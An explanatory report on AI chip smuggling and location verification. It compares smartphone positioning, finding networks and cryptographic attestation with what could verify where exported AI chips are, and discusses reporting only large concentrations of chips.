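# Locating AI Chips with Smartphone Tracking Technology, and Reporting Only Large Concentrations

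## Why would anyone check where AI chips are?

Governments want to know where AI chips are mainly because of smuggling. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running large AI models in data centres. The usual reference point is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. Location verification means checking where a chip physically is after its maker has sold it, using evidence that its holder cannot easily fake. Phones already routinely find and report their own positions, so the same technology might work on chips.

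### Chips, servers and clusters

Data centres usually install AI chips in servers, large computers with eight chips each. Servers are expensive. In August 2026, Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 of them into China. They were worth roughly $40 million, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*, or more than half a million dollars each. A cluster is many servers connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job.

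To train a large model, developers split the calculation among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange partial results. By one outside estimate from 2023, OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, to train GPT-4. If the run took ninety days, a single A100 would need more than 6,000 years to do the same work, and it doesn't have enough memory to hold the model. One chip or one server can still run a smaller model or serve a university laboratory. The commentator Crawford (2026) writes in *Where Are the Chips Now?* that the security danger is large pools of computing that help China build and run more capable AI, with possible military uses, rather than each individual chip.

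Chips also differ in computing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026, which came to 2 million H100-equivalents.

### The export rules and the agency behind them

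The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the export rules. The department first controlled advanced chips as a class in October 2022 and widened the controls a year later. In April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to be legal in China. It dropped that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025 the US government said it would allow sales of the much stronger H200. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation remained restricted. On November 17, 2026, the department announced restrictions on shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's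 *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The rules on where a given chip may legally be have therefore changed several times in four years, and a system for checking locations would have to be updated to match.

BIS has few people to check where chips are. Grunewald and Fist (2025) reported in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia and a total budget of $191 million. Chinese law and a US–China agreement reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. The administration has since asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests this would still leave a gap.

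The way chips reach their buyers makes export rules harder to enforce. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many pass through a server builder such as Super Micro or Dell, then one of a few big distributors, then one of many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under current law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips, meaning to move legally sold chips to a place or user that the export rules forbid. Erich Grunewald described the usual pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. A shipment may contain anywhere from a handful of chips to 10,000.

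Two cases dominate the public record. US prosecutors allege that people at Super Micro sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a pass-through company that was redirecting them to China, and that they set up dummy servers to satisfy inspectors. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own inventory of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that any diversion was taking place, but on December 3, 2026 he told a Senate committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) contrasts this testimony with his earlier assurances. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)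 quotes him as saying the diversion happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". Huang has an interest in that account because it puts the fault well away from Nvidia, but it fits the sales chain.

### How many chips have gone

Nobody knows how many AI chips have been diverted to China, and the published figures are modelled estimates. The most detailed is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3 per cent of the world's.

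Epoch reached its estimate by two routes. On the export side, its researchers listed every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of that, so the estimate depends heavily on two cases. The researchers then lowered the total to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters most. They assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion is detected, with a middle value of 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators have found 100,000 chips, a detection rate of 80 per cent implies 125,000 in total, and a rate of 10 per cent implies a million.

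The estimate from the Chinese side multiplies the number of black-market vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. Journalists have found some evidence on both numbers, but plausible sales per vendor range from about 200 to 12,000 chips. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the export side.

Grunewald and Fist had earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They too extrapolated from known cases and vendors. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and inferred a stock of around 100,000 H100s, a figure they call patchy and likely unreliable. More recently, Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, quoted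 an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, equal to one or two leading AI supercomputers. Tavenner does not give a source for the estimate, but it is close to Epoch's count in chips rather than H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
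| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 chips | 211,000 to 1.1 million |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Figure quoted by Tavenner | 2024–2025 | over 450,000 chips | none given |

These estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, and Epoch borrowed the CNAS method for its vendor model. Customs data are more independent. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Nvidia replied in October 2026 that the diversion in recent court cases came to less than half of one per cent. That figure leaves out any diversion the courts have not seen, which is what is in dispute.

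A location check would help even if it stopped no smugglers, because it would show which chips had been diverted and who had handled them. Grunewald and Fist recommend it partly for this reason.

### Tracking, reporting and verifying

People arguing about "tracking chips" mean different things by the phrase. Strictly, tracking means following an object continuously. US authorities have done this with some AI servers by hiding trackers, some about the size of a smartphone, in shipments, according to I-Connect007's summary of a Reuters investigation. These trackers follow suspect shipments, and nobody proposes hiding one in every server.

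A reported location is only as reliable as its source. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia chips, 32 of them the restricted B300 model, behind internet addresses that databases place in China. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports Lava's warning that the addresses were not definitive, because an operator can route traffic through China while the hardware sits elsewhere. A smuggler could likewise route traffic from chips in China through another country.

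Verifying a chip's location means testing its stated position against evidence that the person reporting it cannot easily fake. The checks can be occasional and approximate. For most export rules, it is enough to establish that a chip is not in China, and a verifier can do that without knowing which building it is in.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that real-time tracking of chips is not feasible at scale and that operators can send simple location pings through proxies. The first argument concerns tracking and the second concerns unverified reports, so neither settles whether occasional verification would work. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports location checks, answers that the proposed checks would confirm only an approximate region. Hoefer's other objection also applies to occasional verification, because a chip's location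 does not show whom it serves. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

The holder of a chip is whoever physically controls it, honest or not. The verifier is whoever checks its location, whether the maker, an auditor or a government. Sometimes they are the same. Google, according to Reuters, already tracks the AI chips in its own data centres for security. Like the owner of a lost phone, such a holder wants the device to be found. A smuggler wants the chip to stay hidden, and he controls its power supply, its network connection and the room around it.

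That is why checks on chips rely on cryptography. A device key is a secret number stored in a chip at manufacture, which the chip uses to sign messages that prove its identity. The chip on a bank card works in much the same way, letting a shop's terminal confirm that the card is genuine without receiving the secret. Attestation is a message, signed with the device key, that identifies the chip and the software it runs. Banking apps commonly request something similar, and may refuse to work on a phone whose system software has been altered. Nvidia's data-centre chips already come with the necessary certificate, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*.

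An attestation identifies a chip but doesn't show where it is. Someone can spoof the location by feeding a device or a verifier false signals so that it accepts a wrong position, much as Pokémon Go players have made their phones report a city they were not in. An adversary with physical access could also potentially extract the attestation key, as Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware quirks instead, but have so far tested the method only on a small scale.

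### Two ideas borrowed from elsewhere

The press now often compares locating chips to locating phones. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA*, drawing on an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, likens the checks that Congress is considering to Apple's Find My, which people use to find a lost iPhone or pair of earphones. But El Español goes on to describe ping-based location verification, in which servers at known places time a chip's signed replies, and this is not how phones are located.

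Most others who mention phones do so to contrast them with AI chips. GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* holds that satellite positioning suits phones and laptops, while AI chips need to be located by timing signals. GeoComply sells location technology, so it is not a neutral judge. Tom's Hardware calls GPS impractical in data centres. Mike Borza, a scientist at the chip-design company Synopsys, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that a device that locates itself needs built-in radio or network technology, and that somebody must map the fixed wireless equipment around it. But phones use several methods besides GPS, and the first question is whether any of them, alone or combined, could locate an AI chip whose holder may be hostile.

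The other idea is to limit what the verifier learns. Nvidia has resisted location rules partly from fear of losing foreign customers' trust, and Hoefer warns that a central record of chip positions could expose sensitive sites. If the worry is large pools of computing, a verifier has little use for the address of every university server. Under threshold reporting, the verifier learns a location only when at least a set number of chips are there. This would keep small holders' locations private, but it would also miss a smuggled parcel of a dozen chips until they joined a group large enough to report. As of December 2026, no published design appears to combine phone-style positioning with threshold reporting for AI chips.

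## How does a smartphone find and report its position?

To appear on a map, a lost phone has to measure its position, prove that it is the phone its owner registered, and get the position to the owner, sometimes without an internet connection of its own. Different parts of the phone do these three jobs, and one can fail while the others work. For example, a phone in a basement can prove its identity but report a position on the wrong street.

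### Measuring position

iPhones, iPads and Macs combine signals from satellites, Wi-Fi, mobile networks and Bluetooth, according to Apple's *Location Services support*. Android phones do much the same.

Satellite positioning, of which the American GPS is the best-known system, works by timing. Each satellite carries an atomic clock and continuously broadcasts the time and its own orbit. The phone compares the time stamped on the signal with the time the signal arrives, then multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get a distance. Three distances would fix the phone's position if its clock were perfect. But phones have cheap clocks, and a clock error of one microsecond puts every distance out by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats the clock error as a further unknown. For each satellite i it has an equation:

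ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance, x the phone's position, sᵢ the satellite's position, c the speed of light and b the clock error. The three coordinates of x and the clock error b make four unknowns, so the phone needs signals from at least four satellites.

The format of the civil signals is public, and anyone may use them free of charge. The phone sends nothing back to the satellites, so their operators don't learn where it is. Traditional civil GPS signals carry no cryptographic signature, so a transmitter on the ground can imitate them.

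Under an open sky, a phone with GPS is typically accurate to within 4.9 metres, according to the US government's *GPS Accuracy* page. Very little of that error comes from the satellites, whose average contribution on one day in April 2021 was at most 0.643 metres for 95 per cent of the time. The rest depends on the atmosphere, the receiver and above all the surroundings, because buildings block or reflect the signals. In *Assessing Localization Technologies for Pedestrian Collision Avoidance*, Varughese, Gorospe and colleagues (2026) put an ordinary smartphone at a fixed point, drove a small robot past it, and checked the distances that the phone's position implied. The errors were 1.6 to 14.7 metres on open ground, 17 to 21 metres near a building and 20 to 22 metres under an outdoor roof, though the test had only twelve short runs. Near the building, the error varied by only one to three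 metres within a run, so averaging many readings would not have removed it. Deep inside a large building, a phone often receives no usable satellite signal at all.

Indoors, phones mostly use Wi-Fi to find their position. Every Wi-Fi access point, the part of a router that sends out the radio signal, broadcasts a hardware number, and Apple and Google each keep a database of access points' numbers and locations. According to *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems* (Rye and Levin, 2024), phones that already have their position, usually from satellites, periodically send it in with the numbers and signal strengths of the access points around them. An access point is added to the database once enough phones have detected it for long enough. Another phone can then look up the access points it detects, without joining their networks or turning on its power-hungry satellite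 receiver. Google's server requires at least two access points and returns the phone's position. Apple's returns the positions of the access points and up to 400 of their neighbours, and the phone calculates its own position.

*Buy it Now, Track Me Later* (2025) reports that Apple's database typically locates an access point to within 20 to 30 metres, and that an access point that had been offline took about 30 days to appear. The method is weak because neither company requires a device to show that it detects the access points it asks about. Rye and Levin exploited this to collect the positions of more than 2 billion access points in a year, and could watch some of them move in and out of Ukraine. They also describe a 2009 experiment in which other researchers used decoy access points to make Apple devices compute a position in a distant city.

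Mobile networks give the roughest positions. If a phone detects only one tower, the software has to assume that the phone is at the centre of the area the tower serves, so the error can be as large as that area's radius. The documentation of Ichnaea, the software behind Mozilla's former location service, gives a normal maximum range of 35 kilometres for a tower on the older GSM standard. Operators get more accurate positions by comparing signals at several towers. US rules for emergency calls in the eCFR, the online federal code, require operators that use this approach to come within 100 metres for 67 per cent of calls, judged on outdoor tests. A later rule in the Federal Register (2015) asked all operators to provide either an address that responders could be sent to or a position within 50 metres, for 40 per cent of mobile emergency calls after two years and 70 per cent after five. These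 legal targets give an idea of what regulators thought achievable, but they are not measurements.

Ultra-wideband radio is far more precise, and works only at short range. It measures the distance to one other device, so it gives a place on the map only if that device's position is already known. Heinrich, Krollmann and colleagues (2023), in *Smartphones with UWB*, describe the method. The phone sends out very short pulses, each lasting two nanoseconds or less, whose sharp edges make the moment of arrival easy to pin down. The other device waits for a stated interval and replies. The phone subtracts the interval from the total time and halves what is left:

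d = c·(T_round − T_reply) / 2

The two devices don't need synchronised clocks, and a second exchange in the other direction cancels most of the error from one clock running slightly faster than the other. Ping-based location verification uses the same arithmetic on messages sent over the internet. The newer ultra-wideband standard includes in each message a sequence of pulses derived from a shared secret, so an outsider cannot simply send an early reply to make a device seem closer. The best-known attack on this protection succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time.

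Heinrich and colleagues tested an iPhone, a Samsung Galaxy and a Google Pixel and found an average error below 21 centimetres, with occasional errors of several metres. The phones failed to get a reading in some orientations because the battery, screen and circuit board shield the antenna. Obstacles between devices also increase the error. In *Evaluation of Grid-based Uncertainty Propagation for Collaborative Self-Calibration in Indoor Positioning Systems* (2025), twelve ultra-wideband devices took 132,000 measurements of the distances between them. The median error was 21 centimetres along a clear path and 69 centimetres along a blocked one, but a quarter of the blocked measurements were wrong by about 3.8 metres or more.

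### Proving which phone it is

A position is of little use unless the recipient can tell which phone it belongs to. An iPhone has a Secure Enclave, a small processor on the main chip that runs separately from the rest of it. Each Secure Enclave has its own device key, which the rest of the phone cannot read. Apps can have it create more keys and sign messages with them, and Apple's servers can certify that such a key belongs to a genuine Apple device. Because the private keys never leave the Secure Enclave, an attacker who took over the phone's other software might get it to sign something but could not copy the keys to another phone. Android phones keep their keys in a separate security chip or in an isolated part of the main processor.

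Apple uses this hardware identity to keep thieves from using stolen phones. When an owner turns on Find My, Apple's servers link the phone to the owner's account. Under Activation Lock, which Apple introduced in 2013, anyone who later erases the phone must activate it again over the internet, and Apple's server will not complete the activation without the owner's credentials. The thief cannot easily avoid this by installing other system software, because an iPhone starts only software that Apple has signed. The stolen phone is therefore worth little more than its parts. The lock depends on an identity that the thief cannot change, a server that keeps the list of owners, and an activation step that every phone must complete before use, and it never uses the phone's position.

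Trackers, the coin-sized tags that people attach to keys and luggage, can have much weaker protection. *Okay Google, Where's My Tracker?* (Böttger, Matern and colleagues, 2025), a reverse-engineering study of Google's system for finding lost items, found that the system's trackers have no activation lock, so anyone holding one can reset it, for instance by pressing a button.

### Reporting through other people's phones

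A phone with an internet connection can send its position directly to its owner's account. Apple first offered this service in 2010 as Find My iPhone, according to *Symbolic verification of Apple's Find My location-tracking protocol* (2025). Since 2019 Apple has also been able to locate offline devices through a finding network, in which passing phones detect a lost item by Bluetooth and report its position. Apple's network has nearly a billion devices. Samsung also has one, and Google launched its own for Android phones in April 2024.

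A typical item is Apple's AirTag, a tracker with no satellite receiver and no internet connection. Its position reaches the owner as follows.

1. During setup, the owner's phone and the tag agree on the secrets from which both will compute a series of key pairs. Each pair has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which alone can decrypt it.
2. When the tag loses contact with the owner's phone, it starts to broadcast its current public key by Bluetooth. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Snatcher*, measured this in an office, a mall, a cafeteria and the subway. Contact broke at 11 to 19 metres, and an AirTag then took about 13 minutes to begin broadcasting as lost.
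3. A stranger's iPhone picks up the broadcast, works out its own position and encrypts that position with the tag's public key. It uploads the result to Apple, with a label computed from the public key. The stranger notices nothing.
4. The owner's phone recomputes the public keys that the tag must have broadcast during the period of interest. From these it works out the labels, and it downloads every report that carries one of them.
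5. The owner's phone decrypts the reports with the matching private keys and combines them into one estimate.

The owner therefore sees the position of the stranger's phone, and the tag may be anywhere within Bluetooth range of it.

The public key has to change, or anyone with a Bluetooth receiver could follow the item around. Apple's *Find My security* page gives the method for its own devices, which switch to a new key about every 15 minutes. Each device starts with a private key d, a public key P and a secret number that it updates at every step. From the updated secret it computes two large numbers, uᵢ and vᵢ, and from these the next pair of keys:

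dᵢ = uᵢ·d + vᵢ and Pᵢ = uᵢ·P + vᵢ·G

G is a fixed, public point on an elliptic curve, and P is d·G, so Pᵢ equals dᵢ·G and the two new keys match. Anything that holds P and the secret can compute every public key in the series, but only someone who also has d can compute the private keys and read the reports. To an outsider, successive public keys look like unrelated random numbers.

A lost AirTag is easier to follow than a lost iPhone. Ren and colleagues found that the AirTag keeps the same Bluetooth address for about 24 hours, whereas the iPhone changes its address every 15 minutes. They think Apple probably chose the longer interval on purpose, because stalkers hide AirTags in people's bags and cars, and a victim's phone can warn them only if it recognises that the same tag has been nearby for hours.

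### What Apple and Google can see

Apple never holds the keys that decrypt the reports, so it cannot read the positions it stores. It stores them under labels that it cannot trace back to a public key without already having that key. Uploads from strangers' phones contain no login or other identifying information, and Apple says it keeps nothing that would connect the finder with the owner. The encryption guarantees that the positions stay secret, but anonymity depends partly on trusting Apple, because its servers receive the internet address each upload comes from and outsiders cannot check what Apple logs.

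Heinrich, Stute and colleagues (2021) were the first to analyse the network independently, in *Who Can Find My Devices?*. They found a weak point on the owner's side, where an ordinary Mac app with no special permissions could download and decrypt the user's locations, as Böttger and colleagues recount.

Google can see more, because the owner's phone uploads, up to four days ahead, shortened versions of the identifiers that a tracker will broadcast. This lets Google match every report to a tracker and to an owner's account. It cannot read the latitude, longitude or altitude, but it can read the time of each sighting and the stated accuracy. Böttger and colleagues also found that a phone reuses the same authentication code for several uploads, so if one phone reports two trackers within seconds of each other, Google can infer that the trackers were in the same place. In their example, police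 record the Bluetooth signals of the trackers at a demonstration. Google could name the owners and work out which other people's trackers had been nearby. They give no evidence that Google has done this.

The study also found an exception to Google's promise that locations are always encrypted. When a Google smart speaker detects a tracker that belongs to the same account, it can upload a readable label such as "Alice's Home". However, Google by default withholds a tracker's position until several phones have detected it, a protection that Apple's network lacks.

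### How fast and how accurate are finding networks?

*I Tag, You Tag, Everybody Tags!* (Ibrahim, Asim and colleagues, 2023) describes the first large field test, in which four volunteers carried tags through six countries in 2022. Locating a tag to within 100 metres usually took at least ten minutes. With an hour's delay, the tags revealed about half of a person's movements to within 10 metres.

The same group then repeated the test on a much larger scale in *A Tale of Three Location Trackers* (Jang, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-two volunteers travelled 177,621 kilometres through 29 countries, each carrying an Android phone with an AirTag, a Samsung SmartTag and a Tile tracker fixed to its back. The phone recorded its own position every second for comparison. The researchers discarded all data recorded within 300 metres of where a volunteer slept, so that a neighbour's phone could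 not inflate the results, which left about a quarter of the data.

Fresh reports were fairly accurate, with a median error of 22 metres for the AirTag, 23 for the SmartTag and 17 for the Tile, though a few were much worse. The wait for a report was the bigger limitation. Even with all three networks pooled, a position within 100 metres of the true location arrived in fewer than a fifth of one-minute periods and about 80 per cent of two-hour periods.

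The number of suitable phones nearby made the largest difference. In five countries where iPhones had more than 40 per cent of the market, the AirTag's reported position was within 10 metres about 80 per cent of the time, given an hour. In eleven countries where iPhones had less than 20 per cent, the figure was 38 per cent. Each country had few volunteers, so the individual percentages are rough, but a separate test in a university cafeteria found a similar pattern. An AirTag there produced fewer than ten updates an hour with 20 or fewer Apple devices around, and more than 45 with over 300. A tag in a building that few people enter, such as a data centre, would have very few phones nearby to report its position.

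Jang and colleagues also checked the margin of error given with each location report. The true position was within that margin 69 per cent of the time for AirTags, about the same as for satellite positioning on Android, but only 30 per cent of the time for SmartTags. Samsung's stated margins were therefore too small.

Böttger and colleagues compared Google's network with Apple's using two identical circuit boards, one broadcasting as a Google tracker and the other as an Apple one, at the same power and rate. They carried both boards on a 50-minute trip by tram and regional train and on a one-hour walk through a large city.

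| | Google, tram and train | Apple, tram and train | Google, walk | Apple, walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations received | 166 | 906 | 242 | 1,218 |
| Median error | 122 m | 57 m | 49 m | 33 m |
| Average error | 1,215 m | 714 m | 131 m | 63 m |
| Average delay | 73 s | 1,247 s | 78 s | 1,244 s |
| Longest gap between locations | 273 s | 134 s | 429 s | 95 s |

Apple's network produced five times as many locations as Google's, and more accurate ones, but they arrived about 20 minutes late on average. Apple's phones often send reports in batches, while an Android phone with its screen on sends them immediately. Google's network produced fewer locations partly because Google accepts a report on a given tracker from the same phone only about once every nine hours, to make the network less useful to stalkers. Google also discards older locations as new ones come in, so the researchers, who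 checked every 30 seconds, probably missed some. The study covers one trip of each kind in one region, where Android phones outnumbered iPhones by about two to one, and the gap could be quite different elsewhere.

### False tags and false positions

A report from a finding network is evidence that some phone received a certain key by Bluetooth. It is much weaker evidence of which object sent the key or where that object was.

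Some early networks did not even verify that a phone had been near the tag it reported. *Toward a Secure Crowdsourced Location Tracking System* (Garg, Machiry and colleagues, 2021) lists the conditions a secure network must meet, including that nobody can fake a tag or a position. None of the five commercial trackers it examines met them all. With one, TrackR, a person could submit a false position for somebody else's tag without being near it.

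Google now guards against false reports with a form of attestation, and discards reports from phones whose system software has lost its normal protections. Böttger and colleagues tried to get around this check and failed. But the check covers only the reporting phone. If someone copies a tag's broadcast and repeats it elsewhere, an unmodified phone there will pass every check and report the wrong position for the tag.

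The network has no good way of checking the tag either. Both networks located the circuit boards that Böttger and colleagues carried, although these were not commercial trackers. Researchers at George Mason University showed in 2025 that this could happen to a device without its owner's knowledge. The university's *Find my hacker* describes how they made ordinary computers, phones and smart TVs appear to Apple's network as lost AirTags, with a success rate of 90 per cent. They located a stationary computer to within 10 feet and reconstructed the flight path of a games console on an aeroplane. They told Apple about the problem in July 2024, and Apple acknowledged it in later security updates without disclosing how it would fix it. Junming Chen, the study's lead author, expected the weakness to last for years even after a fix, because many people put off updating their devices.

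## Which phone technologies would work on an AI chip?

The holder of a diverted AI chip, unlike the owner of a lost phone, does not want the device found, and he controls the building around it, its power supply and its network connection. Phone positioning depends on surroundings that nobody has tampered with, such as satellite signals, Wi-Fi routers that are where the database lists them, and the phones of people passing by. Inside a private data centre, the holder controls most of these surroundings.

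A thief who doesn't want to be found can keep a stolen iPhone in a metal box that blocks its signals, and Find My then gives the owner very little information. Activation Lock still makes the phone nearly worthless to the thief because it doesn't depend on the phone's location. For the same reason, a phone's keys and signed software are a better model for AI chips than its radios are.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judges satellite and Wi-Fi positioning probably secure enough for a chip holder who greatly fears discovery, such as an international company under strict supervision. It does not consider either method reliable if the holder has even a moderate incentive to cheat, and a smuggler with a few million dollars' worth of servers has a strong one.

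### Adding a phone's radios to a server

Nvidia's data-centre boards have no radio. They exchange data with the rest of the server through connectors, and the server connects to outside networks by cable. A software update cannot add an antenna, so adding any of a phone's radios to the millions of chips already sold would mean fitting a new part to each server.

Makers could design a radio into future chips, and cost would probably not stop them. In 2020, Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon studied what it would take to embed location tracking in a small controller chip. He told Semiconductor Engineering that the price would have risen from $2 to $5, partly because the work required secure rooms for the final programming and testing. An extra $3 is too much for a $2 product, but it hardly matters on a server that costs more than half a million dollars. It would be harder to establish what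 the radio proves about a chip's location.

Satellite signals often cannot penetrate data-centre walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains, so in practice a receiver needs a cable to an antenna on the roof. Many data centres already have one, because they use satellite time to set their clocks. But the chip's holder controls the cable and can connect something else to the other end. IAPS puts the cost of faking GPS signals at as little as $200. The receiver would then compute a false position and, if it had a device key, sign it. A signed satellite position therefore proves only that a particular receiver got particular signals. Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their navigation messages, which stops a forger from inventing them, but genuine signals relayed from another place would still carry valid signatures. If the receiver was fitted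 after sale, a smuggler can simply leave it in Singapore when he ships the chips.

Wi-Fi and mobile positioning locate a device by the fixed transmitters around it. They work better indoors, and IAPS gives their accuracy as about 50 to 500 metres in most urban areas. The chip would need at least an antenna. Mike Borza of Synopsys expects the extra radio parts and the mapping of transmitters to be expensive and to need a lot of power and software, and he thinks people who want to keep a chip running could easily defeat such a system. Most access points within range in a data hall belong to the holder, who could fake the chip's location by bringing them in from another country. A mobile operator can at least measure a device's position from its own towers without relying on what the device reports, but it would be locating a radio and a SIM card, which need not be in the same country as the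 chip.

IAPS also counts internet addresses as topology-based evidence. Using them requires no new hardware, even for chips already sold, but a chip's holder can disguise its address by routing traffic through another country.

A Bluetooth tag is a small, cheap part with its own battery, but some computers need no tag. Researchers at George Mason University made ordinary computers broadcast as lost AirTags by searching for a key that fitted each machine's existing Bluetooth address, which avoided the administrator rights needed to change the address. A server maker could presumably do this openly with any server that had a Bluetooth radio, though data-centre servers normally lack one. Both methods rely on nearby phones to report the signal, but a locked hall may have only a handful of technicians a day, and their employer can make them leave their phones at the door. A report from the finding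 network also wouldn't show whether a tag was still attached to its server.

Ultra-wideband works better against a dishonest chip holder, because the newer standard makes it hard to shorten a measured distance. Each server would need a radio, and the verifier would need an anchor, which is a trusted device at a known place. If a server is three metres from an anchor in Dublin, the server is in Dublin. But the anchor sits in the holder's building, and if he moves it along with the servers, the measured distances will still be correct while the inferred location is wrong. Someone therefore has to fix the anchor in place and check that it hasn't moved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests sending international inspectors to count chips and install security cameras, so that nobody can remove declared chips unnoticed. The inspectors could install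 an anchor on the same visit, but it would add little if cameras were already watching the chips.

Neighbouring machines can also act as each other's anchors. Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida and co-founder of the security company Caspia Technologies, described to Semiconductor Engineering a product in which each system regularly pings the systems around it. If somebody removes one, its neighbours stop getting replies, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group. Tehranipoor said of the method, "you don't know exactly where they are, but you know they're together". That would be useful to a verifier who cares only about large concentrations, and servers in a cluster could ping each other over their existing cables. Tehranipoor has a product to sell, and the article gives no test results.

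### Keys and signed software

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) compares AI chips with iPhones, whose Secure Enclave ensures that they run only legitimate firmware (the low-level software that starts a device) and a legitimate operating system. This helps deter theft and keeps out unauthorised apps. CNAS finds similar mechanisms in other products. Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many video games use a security chip called a trusted platform module to prevent cheating. Chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the features that location checks would need, and some firms offer licences that let them remotely switch off certain chip functions.

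Nvidia first built attestation into its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100, according to its speakers in the programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026). It did so for confidential computing, in which a customer processes secret data on a rented machine without letting the machine's operator read it. The customer has much the same problem as someone verifying a chip's location, since both have to trust a chip in somebody else's building. Attestation works in four steps.

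1. At manufacture, each chip receives a device key, which stays on the chip itself, and Nvidia issues a certificate for it.
2. The verifier sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of its firmware and settings, and signs the fingerprint together with the random number.
4. The verifier checks the signature against Nvidia's certificate and the fingerprint against a list of correct values that Nvidia supplies. The random number shows that the reply is new and not a recording.

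None of these steps shows where the chip is.

Blackwell chips have more extensive security and attestation functions than earlier generations. Nvidia planned its location feature for Blackwell first and was exploring ways to include Hopper and the older Ampere generation, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The resulting service, Fleet Intelligence, monitors Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100, a Hopper chip, can sign attestation reports for confidential-computing customers, but Fleet Intelligence does not yet include that check.

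Since the necessary parts are already on the chips, makers can add location checks through software. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update for its chips to communicate with trusted servers, and that he did not expect this to be much work. Phone owners usually want updates, but a smuggler can choose not to install them. Software would therefore reach chips whose holders cooperate and miss many of those already in China. CNAS describes a way to make holders of future chips install updates. A chip would need a current licence that it gradually uses up, and it would slow down or stop when the licence ran out, so its holder would have to keep the chip up to date.

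Every phone has a unique identification number, the IMEI, which it sends when it joins a mobile network. The network checks the number against a list of stolen phones and refuses to connect any that match. IAPS gives this as a familiar example of attestation. It works because a phone is of little use without a network. No chip design can copy that advantage, since a smuggled cluster can train models for years without contacting anyone outside the building.

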